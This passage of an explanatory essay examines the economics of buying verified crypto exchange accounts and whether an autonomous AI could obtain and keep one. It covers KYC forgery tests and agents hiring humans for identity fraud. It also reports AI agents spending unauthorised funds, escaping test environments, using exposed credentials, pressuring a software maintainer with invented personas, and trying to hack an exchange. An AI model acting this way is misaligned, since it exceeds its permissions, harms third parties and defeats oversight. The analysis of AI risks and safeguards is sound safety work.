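Small traders had more opportunity in obscure coins. Traders who specialised in these coins typically traded less than $5,000 at a time, and half of their trades earned more than 0.4%, enough to cover an ordinary customer's fee. But selling an obscure coin moves its price a lot, and Wu and colleagues left out this cost. The smaller traders also lost market share over the period, and some gave up.

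Access to both kinds of exchange can still be valuable to a business that is already fast. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) follows Kairos, a company that bought priority access to the blockchain Arbitrum and resold it to traders. Kairos paid about 301 ether for the access and collected about 12 in payments visible on the blockchain. It was unprofitable before it added a service for arbitrage with centralised exchanges. Traders pay for that service privately, so outsiders can't tell whether it made Kairos profitable, but the arbitrage profits appeared large enough to cover the cost.

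### What a bought retail account lacks

Leo would pay an ordinary customer's fees on Maria's account. Binance gives better terms to customers in its VIP programme, but in the 2024 schedule, customers at the first two VIP levels pay the same 0.1% as everyone else to fill an existing order, which is what an arbitrageur does when he needs to trade immediately. The first reduction comes at the third level, which requires $20 million of trading in 30 days, and the lowest rate requires $4 billion. To reach the third level with $10,000, Leo would have to trade his whole balance 2,000 times in a month and, at 0.1%, pay $20,000 in fees.

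The third level also requires customers to hold BNB, and in March Binance (2026) lowered the required amount from 250 to 100. Customers can now qualify through their assets instead of their trading, and in July Binance (2026) reduced the assets needed for the third level from $3 million to $1 million. But few people would put $1 million in a bought account, because a stranger can reclaim it.

Some exchanges offer low fees to all customers. Binance.US charges everyone 0.02% or less to fill an existing order, from the first trade, and nothing to post an order and wait. Leo would pay $2 instead of $10 on his $10,020 sale. The fees on a bought account there would be nearly the same as those Binance's largest customers pay, though Leo would still need enough buyers at the quoted price.

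Identity checks are harder to get around for credit. In May, Binance (2026) extended its institutional loans to all VIP customers that have passed KYB. They can borrow between $1 million and $10 million and trade with up to five times their own money. An individual's account doesn't qualify, however much its user trades. A company with a nominee director might, but the exchange would have a strong reason to ask who runs the company before lending it millions of dollars.

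VIP customers also get higher withdrawal limits, round-the-clock support and a dedicated manager, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. An honest trading firm can call that manager to explain an unusual transfer before it causes a freeze. Leo can't make that call without pretending to be Maria. Trading more to earn better terms also makes his activity look less like that of the person on file.

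### The return a bought account has to earn

A simple model shows how much Leo's software would have to earn. An account costs C and works with probability q, so Leo spends C/q on average to get a working one. He keeps a balance B in it and loses all of it if the exchange freezes the account or Maria takes it back, which happens at a combined monthly rate h. His software earns a monthly return r on the balance, and he withdraws the profit as he earns it.

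If the rate is constant, the account lasts 1/h months on average. During that time Leo earns rB/h. He eventually loses the balance as well as what he spent on buying the account, so he makes money on average only if

> rB/h > B + C/q

or, after multiplying both sides by h/B,

> r > h(1 + C/(qB)).

Resistant AI found an average price of $350 for verified accounts of many kinds. At that price, if 70% of purchases work, a working account costs $500 on average. If 10% of accounts are lost each month, an account lasts ten months on average. With a balance of $10,000, Leo must earn $10,500 over those ten months to cover the account and the lost balance and break even. That is $1,050 a month, or 10.5% of the balance.

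Of the $1,050, $1,000 covers the expected loss of the balance and only $50 covers the account.

| Change to the assumptions | Monthly return needed | Monthly profit needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | $1,050 |
| The account is free | 10% | $1,000 |
| The account costs $700 | 11% | $1,100 |
| The balance is $20,000 | 10.25% | $2,050 |
| The balance is $1,000 | 15% | $150 |
| Losses fall to 5% a month | 5.25% | $525 |
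| Losses rise to 20% a month | 21% | $2,100 |

The return Leo needs rises by half a percentage point if the price of accounts doubles, but it doubles if he loses accounts twice as often. Faster detection would therefore discourage people like him far more than higher account prices would.

A return of 10.5% a month is very high for trading. It comes to 126% a year even without reinvesting the profits. In the worked example, with a 0.2% gap and ordinary fees, Leo made about $2 per trade. To reach 10.5% a month, he would need about 530 such trades, or 18 a day, and each one uses up all the ether he holds at the exchange.

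Even at 10.5%, most buyers would lose money. Leo's profits cover his costs only after ten months, and under these assumptions 37% of accounts last that long. Buyers break even on average because a minority of accounts last for years.

### Why launderers can afford the risk

A trader has to leave money in the account, while a launderer can move it out quickly. If accounts are lost at a rate of 10% a month, a $10,000 balance held for a month has an expected loss of about $1,000. If the same money passes through in an hour, the expected loss is about $1.40.

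That comparison understates the launderer's risk, because stolen money may itself trigger a freeze. Suppose instead that he moves $100,000 through the account once, with a 2% chance of losing it, and then discards the account. His expected cost is $2,000 in losses plus $500 for a working account, or 2.5% of the amount moved. Chainalysis found sellers of stolen cryptocurrency accepting prices as much as 10–20% below the usual rate, so 2.5% would be cheap.

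Leo can't copy this by trading for only a short time. If he plans to withdraw his balance after one month, he is less likely to lose it, but he has only one month of profit to cover the price of the account, so the return he needs rises to about 15%. The launderer already has his gain and only has to keep most of it, while Leo has to earn back every expected loss from small differences in price.

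### What the model leaves out

An exchange may eventually release some of a frozen balance, or Maria may recover it and share it with Leo. If he loses only half the balance on average, the return he needs falls from 10.5% to 5.5%. But he also loses any profits he hasn't withdrawn before the freeze, and a low withdrawal limit could keep a lot of them in the account.

Splitting the money among several accounts makes Leo less likely to lose everything at once, but only if the exchange catches the accounts separately. With $2,000 in each of five accounts, he pays for five accounts and needs a return of 12.5% a month. If discovering one account leads the exchange to the other four, each account faces the combined risk of all five, so the rate of loss rises to 50% a month and the return he needs rises to 62.5%.

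Nobody has published a reliable figure for h, and the rate is unlikely to stay constant. Using a new device may raise the risk of a freeze in the first days, and heavier trading may attract attention. If Leo trades twice as much and this doubles both his profit and the risk of a freeze, he is no better off.

The model also ignores the chance of prosecution and the money Maria might demand to keep quiet. Both would raise the return Leo needs.

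### Trading only where nobody asks

Leo's software could stay on decentralised exchanges and avoid the risk of a freeze at a centralised one. These markets are now large. DefiLlama (2026), which tracks decentralised finance, counted $213.6 billion in spot trading over the 30 days to 5 December and $13.1 billion on the last day.

Decentralised exchanges have also gained market share, though data companies disagree on the details. CoinGecko's figures, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Trading*, show their share of spot trading rising from 6.9% in January 2024 to 13.6% in January 2026, with a peak of 24.5% in June 2025. The Block puts the record in July 2026, when decentralised volume was 24% of centralised volume, or about 19% of the total. The ratio had been 17% a year earlier. Part of the rise came from people trading less on centralised exchanges.

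Arbitrageurs contribute some of these volumes, so not all of the trading is independent demand. In *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain*, they accounted for 15% of the trading measured on Base after the speed-up. If nobody traded against centralised exchanges, decentralised prices would follow the wider market less closely.

Decentralised exchanges also let people trade with borrowed money through perpetual futures. These contracts follow an asset's price and never expire, and traders typically put up only part of a contract's value. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Leads Perpetual DEX Trading With $62.581 Billion in Seven Days* (2026) reports weekly volume of about $62.6 billion at Hyperliquid, the largest decentralised venue for these contracts, and $19.5 billion at Lighter, a large rival. But monthly volume on decentralised exchanges fell from $1.36 trillion in October 2025 to $699 billion in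 March 2026, according to ForkLog's *Perp-DEX Trading Volumes Plummet Over 50% Since October*.

Leo could also do arbitrage without an exchange account. When prices differ between two decentralised exchanges on the same blockchain, software can buy on one and sell on the other in a single transaction, so either both trades go through or neither does. Wu and colleagues report that this kind of arbitrage had earned a total comparable to their $233.8 million, though over a longer period. Traders who use it face the same competition for a place in the block.

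Maria's account should therefore be compared with what the software could earn without it. Suppose it could earn 2% a month on $10,000 at decentralised exchanges. Those have risks too, such as faulty code, but assume for simplicity that Leo never loses his balance there. Maria's account then has to earn slightly more than 12.5% a month. That covers the original 10.5% and the 2% he gives up, plus a little extra because any balance he loses in her account would have gone on earning 2% elsewhere.

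## Could an autonomous AI get and keep such an account?

So far, Leo has helped his software by finding the seller and paying for the account, and he would have to track down Maria if the exchange asked for a new selfie. An autonomous AI pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing it or answering for its actions, so it would have to do all of this itself, as well as trade.

No known incident published by AI companies or government testers involves an AI buying a verified account. That doesn't prove it has never happened. A seller on a messaging app sees only messages and a cryptocurrency payment, and can't tell from these whether the buyer is a person.

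Most of the evidence comes from experiments and incidents that resemble parts of buying an account. Some took place in simulations, some on the live internet during tests, and a few in ordinary use. Results from one setting may not carry over to another. A simulated identity check may be easier to fool than a real one, and testers often switch off safety filters that are present in a model's public versions.

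### The identity check that every model failed

In April 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether AI models could copy themselves across the internet and keep running without human help. It has 20 evaluations with 86 tasks, though the announcement also gives the number of tasks as 65. UK AISI tested seven models and charted the results of the best five.

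In one evaluation, models had to produce a selfie and a photo of a matching fake identity card that would get past a simple, simulated KYC system. All of them failed, and some of the cards were crude drawings. The Institute concluded that models would face "significant barriers accessing traditional financial systems without human enablers."

This result is now out of date. Better image generators came out soon after the tests, and the Institute expected them to raise scores on the KYC check substantially. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

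The 60% does not measure how well models pass KYC checks. A model that always failed one of 11 equally weighted evaluations could still average 91% by passing the rest. The KYC check may not be among the 11, since the Institute says they cover model files, computing power and staying in operation, and does not mention money. It also warns that the tasks are simplified versions of real ones.

RepliBench tested forgery, which a buyer of Maria's account doesn't need at the start because Maria has already passed the check with her own face. The old failures at forgery are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could buy an account. They are more relevant to whether it could keep the account when the exchange asks to see Maria again.

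### Having money to spend

Most published prices for an account are a few hundred dollars or less. The easiest way for an AI to get that much is for someone to give it a wallet. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Terminal of Truths, which received a wallet containing a novelty token and promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million. This happened in ordinary use, and the agent could have afforded thousands of accounts at Resistant AI's average price of $350.

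Other AI systems have taken resources that nobody offered them. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, which used computer chips assigned to its own training to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. In a June 2026 test, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned." OpenAI calls the wallet a funded test wallet, so the coins may have had little or no value.

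A more capable system can still fail to raise a small sum. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 reached the live internet because of a configuration error. To register an email address, the model needed a phone number, which cost money. It tried to use other people's credentials for online payment services and to find some cryptocurrency, but neither attempt worked. It then found a free email provider and continued.

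Earning money honestly may be slow too. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent with $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. The sender said that payment and freelance sites took too long to pay out. It said it also tried a market where AI agents do tasks for money without an identity check, but the only task there that could pay in time required a $13.27 stake for a chance at $10.50.

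Nobody has confirmed that an AI wrote the email without help, and Schneier agreed that a person might be behind it. An AI that starts with money could clearly afford an account, but one that starts with nothing might not. Raising a $10,000 trading balance would be much harder than raising the price of the account.

### Dealing with a human seller

An AI would probably find it easy to talk with a seller. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

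The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI posing as an ordinary buyer might have to accept similar limits, but it would still be as persuasive as a very good debater.

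In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The donations were real, but the participants were in a study and the cause was a well-known charity. The experiments didn't involve bargaining with criminals or keeping someone's cooperation for months. Account sellers also need little persuasion, because they already want to sell.

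The UK AI Security Institute has seen AI pressure a real person who had good reason to refuse. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking exercise that the Institute ran 122 times with seven models. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

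In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The Institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow."

The agent's invented people existed only as accounts and messages, and no identity document was involved, so the incident shows that an AI can make up personas but not that it can pass KYC. The test conditions may also have encouraged the behaviour. Some runs wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the exercise without going beyond the task, and the Institute can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

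### Hiring people through a website

An AI might also find an identity mule without going to a criminal market. A website launched in February 2026 lets AI agents post tasks for people, choose workers and hold their payment. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 tasks visible there on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25.

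Some tasks resembled the trade in verified accounts. One offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account at a financial platform and received 35 applications. Five others paid people $3 to $5 to sign up with cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial platforms through a referral link and complete KYC. Whoever posted those five may have wanted the referral bonuses rather than control of the accounts.

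People can also post tasks through software channels, so a task posted that way doesn't necessarily come from an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the account-fraud tasks to human operators using automation. They have only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond their instructions, such as a coding assistant's account that posted software jobs. Workers couldn't tell whether a poster was an AI either, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every poster that had used a software channel.

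Few of these offers led to work. The tasks had places for 12,049 workers, and Mehta and Deshkumar's figures imply that less than 3% were filled. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog summarising an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, reports that a researcher who obtained the site's internal data found no completed jobs. He also found that more than 400,000 of its 500,000 worker profiles were duplicates. One advertisement offered $200 for each bank account, to be used for money laundering.

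The site may have become more active since then. The company says on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, that it now has live deployments, including a laundromat managed by an AI. A laundromat worker, however, doesn't have to lend anyone an identity. The site shows that people will apply for such tasks, but not that an AI has obtained a usable account through one.

### Surviving fraud by the seller

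An AI that deals with a dishonest seller might lose everything in its wallet, while a human buyer usually loses the price of the account. Marino and Juels describe an agent, AIxbt, that sent about $100,000 in cryptocurrency to an attacker who had covertly given it commands. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Both losses happened in ordinary use, and nobody could reverse the payments.

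AIxbt's loss exposes a weakness that human buyers don't have. An AI reads both its instructions and other people's messages as text, and may mistake one for the other. In another email that Schneier published, a self-described AI agent reported finding 257 social media sites that required a written application. It said eight of them had put hidden or open instructions on the form to catch software that obeyed them. An account seller could use the same trick to steal from an AI.

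Programs on a blockchain can hold a payment until certain conditions are met. Marino and Juels argue that this could help AI agents recruit collaborators who don't trust them, including for crimes. The arrangement works best when software can confirm that the seller has delivered. A program might be able to check that a file has arrived, but it can't easily check whether an exchange account is genuine or whether Maria will take it back next month.

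Ordinary fraud, where the seller takes the money and delivers nothing, is less of an obstacle because the buyer can try again. Suppose an AI has $1,750, enough for five accounts at $350 each. If each purchase independently has a 50% chance of producing a working account, the AI has about a 97% chance of getting at least one. If each purchase has only a 20% chance, the figure is still about 67%.

The purchases may not be independent, because five accounts from one dishonest producer could all fail for the same reason. An AI that can't recognise a bad seller would also repeat its mistake. But for an AI with some money to spare, fraud mostly makes an account more expensive rather than impossible to get. No published experiment has measured how often AI buyers lose money in such a market.

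### Passing later checks

If the exchange asks for re-verification, the AI has to get Maria's help or fake her face on a live camera, because a text chat won't be enough. The only direct test of AI systems on an identity check was RepliBench's simulation, in which the models invented a person and didn't have to match an existing customer. The later scores don't show whether newer models could get Maria's help or fake her face.

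Getting Maria's help is the simpler option. The Ukrainian account traders recommended monthly payments to keep identity owners available. An AI could also pay Maria monthly and keep sending her reminders, but it could do nothing if she stopped reading its messages.

On the hiring site, Mehta and Deshkumar found four tasks offering to pay someone to stand in for another person professionally, including in job interviews. One offered $60 an hour and asked for discretion. These tasks show demand for stand-ins, but they don't show an AI finding someone whose face matches an existing exchange account.

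An AI that fails to buy an account can try again, but one failed check can end its use of an account that already holds money. If the checks are independent, the chance of passing all of them is as shown in the table for different assumed levels of help.

| Chance that Maria helps and passes each check | Passes three checks | Passes twelve checks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 89% |
| 90% | 73% | 28% |
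| 70% | 34% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | Almost zero |

If the exchange checks Maria once a month, even a helper who completes nine checks out of ten is unlikely to keep the account open for a year. Most exchanges probably check less often. A careful AI could leave less money in the account, but it would then earn less in each successful month.

### Keeping the account in use

Published records of AI systems acting without permission mostly cover hours or days. Anthropic reports that the seven runs in which its models broke into other people's systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The AI Security Institute reports an incident in which the unsanctioned activity took place on 25–28 July. In the break-even model, Leo needed an account to last ten months on average, more than 200 times as long as the longest of those seven runs.

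Some agents run for much longer in ordinary use, but people usually pay for their computers and repair them when they break. An autonomous AI would have to keep its own software running too. In RepliBench's simulations, models were better at obtaining computing power than at setting up copies of themselves and keeping them running. The Institute still found this difference in the third quarter of 2025. That evidence is old, and the weakness may not be permanent.

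An account can remain usable after the AI that created it shuts down, if another AI can find the password. During the Institute's July 2026 tests, one agent published instructions for using accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Those accounts were not at an exchange, and using them did not require a face match.

The email to Schneier suggests that an AI might have trouble before anyone asks for identification. The agent that wrote it said identity verification had not blocked it once in twenty hours, because other defences stopped it first, such as puzzles meant to exclude software, rules against new accounts, and websites that refused connections from data centres. The agent's rules also forbade it to defeat identity verification or borrow its operator's identity, so it wouldn't have tried to buy an account.

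Exchanges accept software more readily than many websites do. Ordinary customers use programs to trade, so constant trading doesn't prove that a customer has sold their account. An AI using Maria's account would still leave the same traces as Leo. It might trade more patiently than he would, but no published study has measured whether exchanges find an AI harder to detect.

### Would an AI buy an account or break into one?

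Known cases suggest that an AI might try to use somebody else's account without paying for it. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* describes an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The model also logged in to at least four other services with account details that people had left exposed online. It used those accounts to move and store data, not to trade.

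A closer case appeared in September 2026, when Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported evidence of more attacks by OpenAI's agents. According to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), the most recent activity seemed to include attempts to hack into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade there, which failed. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Fortune's questions about the report, and Transluce's findings don't establish why an agent would try to trade.

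Breaking in would suit an AI that is good at hacking and has no money, but as with any hijacked account, the owner may notice and complain. The two cases show that buying an account is only one way for an AI to reach a service that requires one, but they don't show that an AI could keep trading under another person's name for months.

### Is KYC a serious barrier to AI?

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench announcement supports the view that identity checks are an obstacle for an autonomous AI. AI systems have no legal identity or face of their own, every tested model failed to forge an identity, and exchanges can repeat their checks. Marino and Juels also regard exchanges and other companies that convert cryptocurrency as places where authorities can sometimes exert control. An AI that earns cryptocurrency but can't turn it into dollars may struggle to pay anyone who accepts only dollars.

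The opposing view is that an AI doesn't need its own identity if it can pay someone who has one. Mehta and Deshkumar say the question has become "What can AI agents pay a human to do?" The existing trade in verified accounts is stronger evidence for this view than their 303 tasks. Sellers have supplied fraudsters for years at prices an AI with modest funds could pay, and they have little reason to care who the customer is.

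These positions are closer than they seem, because the Institute's conclusion was about AI systems "without human enablers", and the people who sell and rent out accounts are human enablers. RepliBench therefore can't show that KYC would stop an AI with a helper. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably an AI could find, pay and retain people who are breaking an exchange's rules, and often the law. Advertisements can't settle this, because they don't show whether a helper will still be there in six months.

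On the available evidence, getting an account looks feasible for a current AI that has money, access to messaging apps and no rule against buying one. Keeping a large balance there for months looks much less certain, because Maria can reclaim the account, the exchange can freeze it, and the AI can't appear in person to argue with either. A human buyer has most of the same problems, but he can phone someone, visit a helper or explain himself to a lawyer.

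Marino and Juels give other reasons KYC may matter less than it appears to. More businesses now accept stablecoins, which could reduce the need to convert cryptocurrency at an exchange, and some exchanges check identity poorly. An AI might therefore be able to buy computing power without Maria, though it might still need her for access to a particular market or for a bank transfer.

Researchers could test the disputed part without buying anything from criminals. With an exchange's cooperation, they could give an AI a small budget, let it recruit consenting volunteers for practice accounts, and have the exchange repeat its identity checks over several months. Some of the volunteers could try to cheat the AI. Researchers would learn more about whether an AI can keep an account from this than from another test of whether a model can generate an image of an identity card.

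### An owner who lets an AI trade

Most people who want an AI to trade for them have no reason to buy an account, because they can open one in their own name and connect the AI to it. OECD's *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange* (2026) reports that in April the American exchange Gemini began letting customers connect models such as ChatGPT and Claude to their trading accounts. The models can then place trades and manage risk without the customer approving each step.

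Binance followed in August with a service called Agent OS. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), the service has no built-in limit on losses, so customers have to set limits through subaccounts. A subaccount is a separate part of a customer's account with its own balance. If Leo puts $500 in one and gives an AI access only to that, the AI can't lose the other $9,500. (Both OECD summaries are AI-generated and don't represent the organisation's official views.)

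Tools like these were already spreading before the exchanges launched their own. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public connections between AI models and financial software. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let the AI transfer assets, trade or take other actions as well as read data. The Institute counted published connections and did not measure how many people used them.

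| | AI in a bought account | AI in its owner's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who passes a new selfie check? | Maria, if the AI can still reach her | The owner |
| Who can recover a locked account? | Maria | The owner |
| Who limits what the AI can lose? | The AI itself, or nobody | The owner, if they choose to |
| Who does the exchange hold responsible? | Maria, who may know nothing about the trades | The owner, who connected the AI |

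In the break-even model, a $10,000 balance in a bought account had to earn $1,050 a month. If the owner of an honest account has a 0.5% monthly chance of losing the same balance to a freeze or a hacker, the AI has to earn only about $50 a month to cover that risk.

An owner who connects an AI to an exchange account and never checks on it has created something close to an autonomous trader, though a person is still responsible for it. The owner can also become a victim if the AI goes beyond its instructions, because it already has access to a verified account and doesn't need to buy one. ROME misused computer chips that it already had for training, so this possibility deserves at least as much attention as an AI that tries to buy Maria's login.

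### Tying each agent to a responsible person

An exchange that allows AI trading may want to know which agent placed an order and who is responsible for it. When an agent acts on its own, it isn't yet legally clear who that is. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so when it hires a person, someone else has to be the party to the contract. Candidates include the agent's developer, the company that owns the account it uses, and the platform.

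A scheme that ties AI agents to people could build on the existing identity check. The owner would pass KYC, register the agent and receive a digital credential that the agent presents when it trades. The exchange could then see that the order came from an AI, check what the owner had allowed it to do, and cancel the credential if something went wrong. The credential would identify the owner, not the AI, as the responsible person.

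Parts of such a system already exist or are under development. Marino and Juels mention a proposal for a "trust layer" for agents on Ethereum, and a standard from a group of payment companies for purchases by agents. But an agent can have a good record without the exchange knowing who owns it, so a scheme for recognising agents helps an exchange hold someone responsible only if it also verifies that person's identity.

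Marino and Juels also suggest limiting what an agent can do with cryptocurrency. A wallet could cap the agent's spending or require a human signature as well as the agent's. When a transaction looks unusual, a platform could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a face or fingerprint check in a mobile app. They warn that an AI might deceive people into approving whatever it asks for, and the persuasion experiments make that worry more credible.

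Such a scheme could at least give honest agents a reason to identify themselves. The agent that wrote to Schneier said it disclosed that it was an AI in everything it posted, and websites blocked it just as they would have blocked software that hid what it was. If exchanges gave registered agents access that hidden ones didn't get, owners would have less reason to disguise their agents as people.

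Dishonest owners could still get around the scheme. Leo could pay Maria to register his agent as hers, just as he could pay her to open an account or direct a company. The agent, the credential and the person on record would all be genuine, but Maria would not be the real owner. She could switch the agent off whenever she liked, so Leo would have to keep paying her.
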